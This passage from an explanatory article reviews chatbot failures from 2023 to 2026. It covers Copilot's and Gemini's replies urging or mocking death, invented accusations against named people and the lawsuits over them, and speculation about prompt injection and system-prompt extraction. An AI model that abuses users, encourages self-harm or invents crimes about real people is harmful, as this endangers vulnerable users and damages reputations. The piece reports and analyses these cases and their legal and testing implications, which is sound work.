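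Microsoft renamed the chatbot Copilot later in 2023, and in February 2024 similar replies were in the news. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder and asked Copilot not to use emojis because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, used three more, and wrote that it did not care whether the user lived or died. Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked whether he should "end it all". Copilot told him that he had a lot to live for, but in the same reply wrote "Maybe you don't have anything to live for" and ended with a devil emoji.

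This time Microsoft blamed the users, saying they had written prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems". It said that people using Copilot as intended would not see such replies, and that it had strengthened its filters. Fraser denied using any trick. The request about emojis may well have been a trap, since it made a normally harmless habit of the chatbot cruel. But a person in real danger might ask Fraser's question in the same words, and a company that offers a chatbot to the general public has to expect that. Long sessions do not explain his case either, because the reply turned from comfort to contempt within a few sentences.

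### Tone, testing and competition

Narayanan told the AP that it was "disingenuous" of Microsoft to suggest that the failures were "just a matter of tone", because the chatbot could defame people, leave them deeply disturbed and suggest that they harm others. He is right about the accusation against O'Brien, which would have been just as baseless if worded politely. Even sympathetic outsiders could mistake such failures for a problem of tone. *Incident 503* in the AI Incident Database, which records the threats to von Hagen and Lazar, is automatically classified as exposure to toxic content, although the database has a separate category for failures of AI safety.

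Microsoft defended the release itself as the only way to learn. Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", and Ribas wrote that the company had learned more from two weeks with real users than from several months of laboratory work. Announcing the next version in May, Microsoft (2023) called real-world testing "critical to our success". The argument has some merit. Lazar, no defender of the company, also thinks that nobody can tell how such models will respond to people's prompts without releasing them.

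A company learns from a public trial only if it reads the complaints. Microsoft had already held a public trial in India, and if Gupta's post was genuine, that trial had revealed the problem. Matsakis criticises Microsoft for not initially disclosing the trial or its findings. She does not think companies must withdraw a chatbot whenever it misbehaves, but she regards sharing such basic information as the least that Microsoft's own principle of transparency requires. Her argument does not depend on why Sydney behaved as it did. If Microsoft had published the complaints from its trial, testers and journalists would have known what to look for in February.

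Microsoft also had a commercial reason to hurry. In WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, Narayanan conceded that a company that tries to anticipate every kind of conversation may take so long that a competitor undercuts it, but he still thought Microsoft's release was irresponsible. Jeremy Kahn, who covers AI for Fortune, argued that this competition makes regulation necessary. The ethics consultant Reid Blackman, whom Matsakis cites, made a similar case in the New York Times, calling it "a hopeless strategy at scale" to expect companies to make large financial sacrifices that no law requires.

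The Bing case gives this argument mixed support. Microsoft launched its chatbot while Google was preparing a competitor, Bard, and the release went badly in ways that ChatGPT's had not, which is consistent with haste. But Ribas told the AP that Microsoft had held back in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, because the technology "still was not at the level that we needed". He was concerned about wrong answers rather than hostility, so the company evidently could delay a product for a fault that it was measuring. A rule requiring companies to test for threats and false accusations before a release would have made Microsoft measure those faults too, while a general duty to be careful might have changed little.

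### From threats to dangerous systems

Connor Leahy, who called Sydney a warning shot, drew a much larger conclusion than Kahn or Narayanan. He told TIME that fine-tuning only puts "a nice little mask" on a system whose workings remain alien, and that an unexpected prompt can knock the mask off. He expected such systems to become "existentially dangerous", a threat to human survival, because companies were connecting them to the internet and racing to make them more capable. Von Hagen, who was more hopeful, did not feel at risk from Bing because it could do so little. But he was "scared in the long term" and hoped his experience would draw more attention to alignment, the work of making AI systems act on human values.

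Anyone who infers this danger from the threats has to assume that developers cannot reliably prevent such behaviour, that later systems will be able to do more, and that a system that writes threats would act on them if it could.

The Bing case gives mixed support to the claim about prevention. Mehdi admitted that Microsoft had not quite predicted how people would use the chatbot, and Scott could not explain what it had written to Roose. But ChatGPT rarely insulted anyone, and Lazar (2024) points out in *Frontier AI Ethics* that fine-tuning had let millions of people a month use ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude without scandals of this kind. Sydney therefore looks more like a careless release than proof that prevention is impossible. Leahy could reply that fine-tuning only masks the underlying model, and users did keep finding prompts that defeated ChatGPT's safeguards. Still, if the most careful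 companies can make threats rare, the number of threats depends a good deal on how careful a company is, which regulation can affect.

Leahy was right that later systems would be able to do more. Roose reassured his readers that Bing could talk about hacking but couldn't do it. Bing's only relevant tool was search, and the closest it came to acting against anyone was looking up von Hagen and telling him what it had found. Since then, companies have begun selling AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

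The claim that a threatening system would act on its threats has the least evidence. The same chatbot wrote threats, apologies, love letters and advice about rakes within a few days, and none of these conversations tested what it would do with more powerful tools. Lazar's paper gives a reason to doubt that the wording of a chatbot's replies is much of a guide to how it would act. Fine-tuning works well on text because the people rating the answers judge exactly what the model produces. There is no guarantee that training on text will work equally well when a model takes actions, so an agent's politeness does not establish whether it is safe.

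Lazar, whom Bing had threatened, wrote in his handout that the threats were not a sign of AI "waking up". He also doubted that technical work on existing models would apply to a far more capable kind of system, since nobody can anticipate its abilities. But he thought that a merely simulated agent could do real harm, for example by manipulating people who had grown attached to it, and that this was reason enough to act.

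Roose similarly worried that chatbots would learn to persuade people to do destructive things. This worry is much closer to the evidence than Leahy's prediction, because a chatbot can persuade someone through conversation alone. Sydney had already spent much of an hour telling Roose that he did not love his wife. It failed to convince him, but he was a technology journalist who understood how the program worked, and he still had trouble sleeping afterwards. A lonelier or less informed user might have taken it more seriously.

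In July 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, cited Roose's conversation in testimony to the United States Senate calling for stronger regulation of AI. His testimony as an expert witness shows that the episode had become part of the public debate, but not that Congress had investigated it. No regulator is known to have penalised Microsoft for the threats.

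## False accusations against named people, 2023 to 2026

Bing's chatbot was quarrelling when it linked a reporter to a murder, but most of the false accusations that people have since taken to lawyers, regulators or courts were calm answers to ordinary questions. Some appeared above Google's search results, where people saw them without having set out to use a chatbot. The calm tone probably made the claims easier to believe.

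OpenAI has won the best-known American lawsuit over a chatbot's false accusation, and Meta has settled another. Google is defending several, and in May 2026 it lost the first ruling in a case in Munich.

### How a model invents an accusation

A language model writes about a person by predicting likely next words, without checking a record of facts about them. For someone who appears only occasionally in its training text, many of the likeliest next words come from stories about similar people. In 2023 Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. One of the five examples named Jonathan Turley, a real law professor. ChatGPT invented a plausible incident on a class trip to Alaska and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist.

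Sometimes the person was connected to a real scandal, but the model misstates their role in it. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had reported bribery at a company owned by Australia's central bank. ChatGPT told users that he had gone to prison for the bribery. Articles about the affair would often have mentioned Hood near words like "bribery" and "prison", and the model apparently reproduced that association but left out the fact that he was the whistleblower.

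A model can also confuse two people. James Keene, whose story Apple TV dramatised in *Black Bird*, went into a prison for the FBI to befriend a suspected murderer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the model-written summaries above search results, described him as serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina. The man he befriended is serving a life sentence there.

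Web search does not reliably prevent false accusations, because a summary can include information from a page about a different company with a similar name. In the Munich case, the first source listed in Google's overview was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers accused in the overview.

A leading question can also push the model towards an accusation, and in the Munich publisher's case Google suggested the question. When people typed the name of the publisher's shop into Google, autocomplete offered "Betrugsmasche" (scam). If they accepted the suggestion, the overview began with "Yes".

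### Three complaints against OpenAI

Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI in March 2023 and gave it 28 days to correct the claim. This might have led to the first defamation suit over ChatGPT, but Hood dropped his plan to sue in early 2024, as a newer version of ChatGPT no longer repeated the accusation and a lawsuit would have been expensive. Late that year, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "Brian Hood" or "Jonathan Turley". Such a filter prevents false accusations, but it also prevents ChatGPT from calling Hood a whistleblower or mentioning anyone else with his name.

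Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI over a false accusation by ChatGPT. In May 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but when Riehl tried again it produced a summary in which the complaint accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The real complaint had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl did not publish the claim, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge decided the case for OpenAI without a trial.

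The third complaint came from Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received 21 years in prison. His home town and the number and sex of his children were correct. In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer generated the murder claim, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model and asked the authority to order a correction and impose a fine. No decision on the complaint seems to have been published.

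### Google and Meta

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview which stated that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River over its sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts after reading the claim, and is seeking at least $110 million. Google moved the case to a federal court, which sent it back to the state courts. No ruling on the merits is known.

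Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has sued two companies. While he was criticising Harley-Davidson in August 2024, a motorcycle dealership posted a screenshot in which Meta's chatbot linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In a post quoted by Fortune, Starbuck said that the dealership did this "in an effort to attack me". He sued Meta in April 2025. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he dropped the suit. A report carried by techyes, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot. The two accounts are compatible, since people who settle normally withdraw their suits. The settlement did not decide any question of law, and an ordinary victim could hardly expect to be given such a role.

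In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google for $15 million. He alleges that its chatbots called him a child rapist, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes the company's reply that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading". On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge assumes that his allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim, so Adams has not found that Google defamed him.

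Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained to Google's chief executive at the end of October 2025 about a false rape accusation generated by Gemma, a family of Google models for software developers. Someone had asked Gemma whether she had ever been accused of rape. The answer set the made-up accusation in an election campaign, gave the wrong year for the campaign, and included links that did not support the accusation. Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, the website where people could try it, and said it had never meant the model to answer factual questions from the public. Developers could still use it by other routes. Google had also published Gemma's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so it could not fix copies already downloaded. Blackburn called the answer defamation but is not known to have sued.

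Keene's case is the most recent of these to survive a first challenge. Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let part of it proceed in September 2026. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, which Google had not answered by mid-October. He alleges that Google's overviews made false claims about him from May 2025 until at least late September 2026, long after he had told the company about the errors. One overview cited Wikipedia for his supposed life sentence, although he says the Wikipedia article mentioned no such sentence. If Keene can prove these dates, his case will be much better evidence of a defective product than a single screenshot, because it would show the same error recurring across different searches for sixteen months.

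### What an American libel claim requires

The details vary by state, but a libel claimant in the United States generally has to prove four things. The defendant must have made a false statement of fact about the claimant, published it by communicating it to at least one other person, and been at fault. The statement must also have caused damage, although courts presume damage for some serious accusations. Walters failed on nearly all of these points, partly because of circumstances that other claimants will not share.

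**A false statement of fact.** Nobody disputed that the claim about Walters was untrue, but the court held that it was not a statement of fact, according to *Defamation in the AI Age*, an account of the case by the law firm Haynes Boone. The test is how a reasonable reader would take the words in context. Riehl had read warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes, and ChatGPT had just told him that it could not open the link. He testified that he did not believe the answer at first, and he confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.

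This reasoning fits Riehl well, but it fits much less well for a homeowner who is choosing a solar company and sees, above the search results, a statement that the attorney general is suing one of the companies. Google nevertheless wants to extend it, arguing in the Starbuck case that a reasonable reader would take account of "Google's disclaimers" and of "the well-known evidence of LLM hallucination" (the usual word for a model's inventions), as quoted in Mind Matters (2025), an online magazine scornful of the company's position. Taken literally, this argument would excuse nearly every false accusation by a chatbot and would become stronger as chatbots' errors became better known. A warning on a particular answer about a particular person is more persuasive than a general notice that the product makes mistakes.

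**Publication.** An accusation is not libel if only the person accused has seen it. Only Riehl had received the accusation against Walters, and Holmen may have been the only reader of the story about his sons. Google objects that Starbuck has not identified the prompts that produced the statements or anyone they misled. It also argues that he "himself elicited at least some" of them, which would usually count as consent, and calls his methods a "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations".

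Volokh draws a similar line on his legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). He thinks Starbuck may have a claim if people who saw the statements could have been deceived by them, but not if they already knew about the errors and were investigating further. This is a problem for anyone a chatbot has accused, because they need to test the chatbot to learn what it tells people about them, but their tests prove little about what others have seen. The company's logs could show this, if it kept them. The screenshot from the motorcycle dealership was valuable to Starbuck because a stranger had found the claim, believed it or at least used it, and shown it to the public. Publication is also easy to prove when an AI agent posts its accusations on the web, as one did with accusations against the programmer Scott Shambaugh in February 2026.

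**Fault.** A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. The judge treated Walters as a public figure on the subjects he discusses on air, and found no actual malice. She also found that he would have lost as a private person, because he had offered no testimony, documents or expert report to show that OpenAI had been negligent. She was impressed by the company's "great lengths to reduce hallucination". Short accounts of the case, such as PPC Land's, often attribute his loss to the finding on actual malice.

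That leaves open what would count as reasonable care for a chatbot. Making errors rarer is clearly part of it, but a company can do that and still have no working way to correct the errors people report. An outsider can seldom prove that a company was negligent without its test results and complaint records. In an American lawsuit, the claimant normally gets these through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, but only if the case survives a motion to dismiss. Volokh and Jane Bambauer, another law professor, point out in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* that Delaware's rules for surviving such a motion are unusually permissive. This may partly explain Starbuck's success so far, and he might not have got as far elsewhere.

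Telling the company about the error helps a plaintiff show actual malice. Nobody at Google can know that a sentence is false before the model writes it, but Starbuck alleges that the false statements continued after Google executives and lawyers knew about them. Volokh thinks this might be enough for actual malice if proved. Walters had never asked OpenAI for a correction. A company could answer that it knew about one false sentence and that the model later wrote a different one. This is a fair point because a chatbot words each answer afresh, but it is weaker if the substance of the accusation stays the same. The filter on Hood's name also shows that a company can act on a subject as well as a sentence.

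**Damage.** Walters testified that he had suffered no actual loss. Wolf River had contracts cancelled, which should make its claim much stronger if it can show that customers left because of the overview. Keene is suing for libel per se, which covers accusations so serious, such as murder, that the law may presume harm. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that no American court had yet awarded damages over a chatbot's defamatory statement. The 2026 rulings for Starbuck and Keene only allowed their cases to continue.

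### A chatbot as a witness against its maker

Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately biased its model against him, and cites the chatbot's own statements as part of his evidence. Adams declined to rule this out before discovery, "[s]ensational as that theory may be", writing that Google's AI might be able to "review and understand its own programming".

Clay Calvert, a media-law scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, borrows the judge's word in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026), calling this a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice, with a chatbot that "allegedly rats out its maker". The theory appeals to claimants because actual malice depends on what people at the company knew or believed, which is hard to find out from outside, while anyone can question the chatbot.

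Volokh doesn't think that an AI's statements about the facts or the law count as admissions by its maker, or even as evidence of the facts. His argument is the stronger one. A model does not normally have access to its training records or its makers' emails. If someone asks it whether Google programmed it to hate him, it may produce a confession simply because one fits the story, just as Claude Opus 4 filled in "making paperclips" as its secret goal. It would also be odd for Starbuck to treat a chatbot's confession as true while suing the same company because its chatbots make things up.

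The one exception is that a model can repeat text the company has given it, such as a system prompt. Microsoft confirmed that the instructions a student extracted from Bing's chatbot were genuine. If Google had written an instruction about Starbuck, the chatbot might have revealed it. But Google's records would show whether such an instruction existed, so the chatbot's statement is useful mainly as a reason to search for one. Adams's ruling only allows that search.

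### Whether Section 230 protects generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". This is why people generally cannot sue Google for linking to a libellous page, or Facebook for hosting a libellous post. The law's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

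A chatbot's maker seems to fall within that definition. When ChatGPT wrote that a complaint accused Walters of embezzlement, no other person had supplied the accusation. Volokh and Bambauer conclude that Section 230 does not protect text an AI generates. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 against Walters.

The argument for Section 230 immunity is strongest for summaries. If an overview faithfully repeats a libel from a website, the website provided the information, and the overview resembles the short extracts that search engines have shown for years. This argument does not cover claims that appear in no source, which are the main subject of these lawsuits. No federal appeals court is known to have decided whether the immunity applies. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to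 explicitly exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Congress did not pass it.

### The Munich ruling

A German court considered a similar question under different law. On 20 and 26 January 2026, searches for the online shop Verlagshaus24 together with the word for "scam" produced AI Overviews containing claims that it lured customers into subscriptions and changed its name to avoid detection. The company behind the shop and its subsidiary sought an injunction in Munich, and on 28 May the court granted most of it in case 26 O 869/26 (LG München I, 2026). Google must stop making the claims or risk a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

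German courts had long treated search engines leniently. Under a 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, an operator had to act only when someone told it about an obvious violation of the law, because nobody can check the entire web in advance and the internet would be unusable without search. The Munich court held that this protection does not cover the overviews, which it regarded as Google's own statements. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but treats the theory of liability as unusual.

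The judges gave several reasons for the theory. The overviews answered the query in their own words, under their own headings, and ended with advice. Most importantly, they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, such as a connection between the publishers and unrelated companies. Google alone controls the system and could have checked the overview against its sources without contacting anybody. Overviews are also not essential for using the internet, since the ordinary links remain available.

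The court also noted that victims cannot sue the websites, which never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, as under the old rule, nobody would be liable for a false claim that takes some checking to disprove. This is perhaps the strongest part of the judgment, because it does not depend on whether an overview is more like an article or a list of links.

Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court applied a rule from German press law about people who read only a newspaper's front page. Under that rule, a publisher is liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview also made sense by itself, and it gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check all its sources. The outcome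 might differ for a summary with a prominent warning, but the judges' main point was that being able to check a statement does not excuse whoever made it. Google repeated its argument after losing, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

Google's handling of the complaint did not help its case. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the publishers' lawyer emailed Google on 2 February, Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, and the lawyer resubmitted the complaint through an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Because the publishers had plainly notified Google, the judges did not have to decide whether it would have been liable without a complaint.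 The ruling therefore does not establish that Google is liable from the moment an error appears.

By the time of the hearing, the overview had been changed to include a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company. Google said there was therefore nothing left to forbid. The court disagreed because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again. The publishers lost their challenge to the statement that they worked with a certain debt collection agency. The statement was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers failed to prove it false. They also could not get the court to forbid a conclusion that readers might draw but that the overview had not stated.

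Much of the difference from Walters's case arises because the publishers sought a court order to stop the statements, which under German law requires neither fault nor proof of financial loss. American courts are traditionally reluctant to forbid future statements, so claimants there mostly sue for money and must prove both fault and financial loss. The Munich court also gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression, because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

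The ruling is preliminary. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that on 12 June Google said it planned to appeal and described the case as one about "specific and narrow errors". Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* still listed the injunction as in force that summer, and no decision on an appeal is publicly known. Under German procedure, an appeal over an interim injunction ends at the higher regional court, so only a full lawsuit would allow the Federal Court of Justice to decide whether its 2018 rule covers AI Overviews.

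Other German courts appear to be moving in the same direction. In September 2025 a court in Frankfurt accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the case because the overview was not false. The law firm SKW Schwarz finds the same principle in the Munich judgment and another decision on AI answers, namely that a provider is liable for an output much as if it had written the text if readers would understand it as the provider's own statement.

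### Existing courts or new duties

Some lawyers and judges think ordinary law can deal with these cases. Adams wrote that Starbuck's suit opens "a new frontier for defamation law", but she decided the motion on ordinary precedents. The Munich court applied general provisions of the German Civil Code and issued an enforceable order four months after the searches at issue. Courts can also weigh details that would be hard to anticipate in a statute, such as whether Riehl believed what he read.

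The record since 2023 is less encouraging for people with little money. Hood gave up a strong complaint partly because of the cost. Wolf River and the Munich publishers are businesses with sales to protect, and Starbuck is a prominent campaigner. Holmen, who was the subject of one of the worst accusations, would probably have had no libel claim in the United States because he could not show that anyone else had read it.

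Data-protection law fills some of this gap. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase false data. This duty applies even if no third party has read the claim, and a regulator investigates at no cost to the complainant. noyb argues that a disclaimer does not satisfy the duty. That seems right, because warning that some data may be wrong does not make the data accurate.

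But the GDPR also has gaps. It protects only natural persons, so the Munich court could not apply it to the publishers. Correcting a language model is also harder than correcting a database, because no single entry contains the false sentence. A company can block the output or retrain the model to try to remove the claim, but it may not be able to prove that the claim is gone. Companies can comply with the duty to correct if regulators accept blocking, but may be unable to if regulators require the information to be removed from the model itself. A decision on Holmen's complaint could clarify this, but none has been issued after more than a year and a half, and that delay is itself a weakness of the regulatory route.

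The newer European laws do not offer much more. The Munich court noted that the EU's AI Act lets victims complain to a market surveillance authority but gives them no claim against the company. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not reputational harm.

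Governments are willing to legislate about false information. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) collects 409 laws, proposals and policies from around the world, with the annual number rising from 11 in 2016 to 71 in 2025. Recent measures rely less on general bans on falsehood and more on remedies for victims and duties for platforms. However, these figures are weak evidence of how governments respond to chatbots' accusations, because the collection excludes defamation laws unless they deal specifically with misinformation, and many of the new measures concern deepfakes or elections.

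American legislators also face a constitutional obstacle. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) argues that under current Supreme Court doctrine the First Amendment protects AI-generated content even when it is harmful, and that courts are likely to strike down many duties to remove content or explain how a system selects it. Mei regrets this result and wants the doctrine rebuilt. But her examples are mainly sexual images and political misinformation. American courts have long allowed people to recover damages for defamation if they can prove fault, so a law that helped victims prove an existing claim would probably be safer than one that restricted what companies' models may write.

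The cases suggest that such a law might require companies to accept complaints through one channel, answer them within a fixed time and preserve the relevant logs. Google redirected the publishers' lawyer from an email address to a form, then asked for more information three weeks later. Keene says the claims continued after he complained. Starbuck is struggling to show who saw the statements about him, and Walters had no documents to prove negligence. These duties would address each of these problems without asking a regulator to decide what is true, but they would not help people who never learn what a chatbot has told others about them.

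## Gemini tells a student to die, November 2024

On 13 November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the difficulties ageing adults face. Gemini answered nineteen requests normally. Its twentieth reply began "This is for you, human. You and only you", called him "a burden on society" and "a stain on the universe", and ended "Please die. Please." Reddy told CBS News (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*) that the reply scared him "for more than a day".

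The message insulted Reddy and urged him to die. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, called it a death threat, although it did not say that anyone would harm him. Bing's chatbot had mostly turned hostile during arguments or after personal questions, whereas Reddy had only been asking Gemini for answers to a test.

### A transcript that anyone could open

Reddy's sister Sumedha, who was sitting next to him, posted screenshots on Reddit with a link to the conversation. Gemini lets people share a saved conversation as a page on Google's own website, and VICE invited doubtful readers to check it themselves. In *The Machine Snaps* (2024), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, one participant observed that nobody seemed to know how an outsider could fake such a page. The link therefore made the evidence much stronger than the screenshots and partial quotations that had circulated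 in the Bing case.

Reddy had been pasting questions from an online test into Gemini. His last request began with a statement about children in the United States who live with their grandparents, followed by the answer options, the heading of the next question, the word "Listen" and a statement that people's social networks expand as they age. The request, which a reader copied out in *Gemini AI tells the user to die* (2024), a thread on the Tom's Hardware forum, did not ask for an opinion of Reddy or of humanity.

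Google told CBS News that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that this response had violated its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* quotes another statement, in which Google said that the message appeared to be an isolated incident and that it was working to stop people from sharing or continuing the conversation while it investigated.

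Google called the message "non-sensical", which is fair if it is read as an answer to a true-or-false question. But its sentences make sense, and the Reddys thought that Google's word played down the danger. They told CBS News that if someone who was alone and considering self-harm received such a message, it "could really put them over the edge". Google recognises this danger too, since the safety policies in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on a later version, prohibit content that promotes suicide.

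Vidhay Reddy also raised "the question of liability of harm", pointing out that a person who threatened someone might face repercussions. The comparison is imperfect because a court would usually consider what that person intended. The more practical question is what Google owes to people who receive such a message from its product. The Reddys do not seem to have sued Google over the message, though the Gavalas family later sued the company over Gemini.

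### Hidden provocation, odd formatting and the subject of abuse

Many readers suspected a trick. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* mentions speculation that a malicious instruction had come in through a document or a "Gem", a user-customised version of Gemini. On the Tom's Hardware forum, one reader called the word "Listen" a "smoking gun" for a hidden audio file, though he admitted he could not check. The word may instead have come from the test website, since such sites often have a button that reads a question aloud, and copying the page can copy the button's label too. A post on Google's developer forum, *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die."*, also concludes that Reddy had accidentally pasted in extra text from the test page.

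Reddy said that he did nothing to incite the message. Google did not answer CBS News' specific questions about manipulation, but it presumably had the records of the conversation and a good reason to mention any trick it found. Microsoft had blamed its users' prompts for Copilot's hostile replies nine months earlier, whereas Google admitted that the message violated its policies. Deliberate provocation therefore seems unlikely, but it remains possible because a shared page might not show every file or custom instruction that the model received.

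The odd formatting of Reddy's last request, which ran two test questions together without clearly asking anything, may have contributed to the reply. According to PPC Land, an X user also reported strange replies "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space". This is plausible because many language models treat the space before a word as part of that word's token, so a stray space at the end of a message produces an unusual sequence. Unusual input might make a reply less predictable, but it does not explain why the reply was abusive.

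The homework's subject is a better explanation for Gemini's abusive message. Hackread's *Google's Gemini AI Chatbot Keeps Telling Users to Die* cites a Reddit user who noted that terms such as "psychological abuse" and "elder abuse" appeared 24 times in the conversation. Niusha Shafiabady, a computer scientist at the Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that Gemini had failed to answer the question and produced text based on the conversation's negative theme. Some readers guessed that Gemini was giving an example of verbal abuse without introducing it as one.

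Much of the wording fits that guess. An abuser might well tell a dependent old person that they are a burden and that nobody needs them. But "human" and "a stain on the universe" sound more like a hostile machine in science fiction. The model may have combined the two.

On MetaFilter, one participant suggested that the conversation had outgrown the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. If the beginning had dropped out, a leftover fragment of a definition of abuse could have looked like an instruction to be abusive. The participant first thought the fragment came from Google's system prompt, then decided that Reddy had probably pasted it in. A bigger problem with the theory, raised on the Tom's Hardware forum, is that Gemini 1.5 Pro could process at least 128,000 tokens, far more than twenty homework questions should need. Reddy may have been using a different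 model, but Google has not said which one.

Google does not appear to have published a full account of the incident. Outsiders do not know whether a safety filter checked the reply, what the company changed afterwards, or how often the same twenty requests would produce a hostile message. Google could have measured that rate by running the conversation several thousand times, then repeated the test without the stray text and again without the questions about abuse.

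Without such a test, people guessed at Gemini's motives. Morales suggested in *Gemini AI tells the user to die* that Gemini might have been upset by the research on elder abuse or "simply tired of doing its homework". The post on Google's developer forum argued that Gemini had recognised a cheat and responded appropriately. Someone replied that an AI predicts text and does not feel anger. That is a fair point, but it does not explain why this text was probable.

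### The messages of 15 November

PPC Land reports that on 15 November Gemini urged a user to die. Hackread's headline suggests a series of incidents, but both reports mainly concern the same conversation. Anyone who opened the shared page could continue the chat, and an X user called Snazzah did so, writing "But I don't want to". Gemini drafted several replies, one of which suggested the user would be "happier in the afterlife", and eventually produced a message with crisis resources.

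These drafts show that Google's safeguards did not reliably catch even an explicit exchange about dying. They are not independent evidence of how often a homework session turns hostile, because Gemini wrote them to continue a text that already included "Please die".

Hackread also reports that other users claimed to have received similar messages. It gives no separate transcripts, and the mention of an "afterlife" in these claims suggests that at least some came from the same chat. The public evidence therefore supports one original event with several continuations. Counting each screenshot as a new case would make Gemini look more dangerous than the evidence shows.

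### What one reply says about the rate

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that Google's tools still produced harmful output even though the company had put a lot of effort into preventing it. He blamed commercial pressure to release products quickly. Shafiabady thought developers could not avoid such incidents entirely, and that people should take control of how they respond to them. Reddy's transcript supports both views to some extent, since it shows that the safeguards could fail in a public product. Whether Google had been careless depends largely on how rare the failure was.

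Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a chatbot writes such a message once in every 100 million replies. If it gives a billion replies a day, it will write about ten of these messages a day:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 10

If one recipient in a thousand went public, the press would get a new case about every hundred days, and each could look like an isolated incident. These figures are invented, but the scale is realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries daily, while a typical test set contains hundreds to thousands.

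Suppose the company tests a million ordinary requests before release and gets no hostile reply. If the true rate is p, the probability of a million clean replies in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about three in a million. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, but at a billion replies a day, this still allows up to 3,000 hostile messages a day. If the true rate were one in 100 million, a test of this size would miss the problem 99% of the time. The company would need about 300 million clean replies to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 100 million.

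Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the test requests are a random sample of what people will type. Testers who write tidy questions might never include a half-copied web page like Reddy's.

Jones and colleagues propose a way to get more information from a small test. They estimate the probability that each request would produce a bad reply, instead of recording only whether it did. That probability can be well above zero even if the first reply is harmless. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest requests in the test to the riskiest request in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

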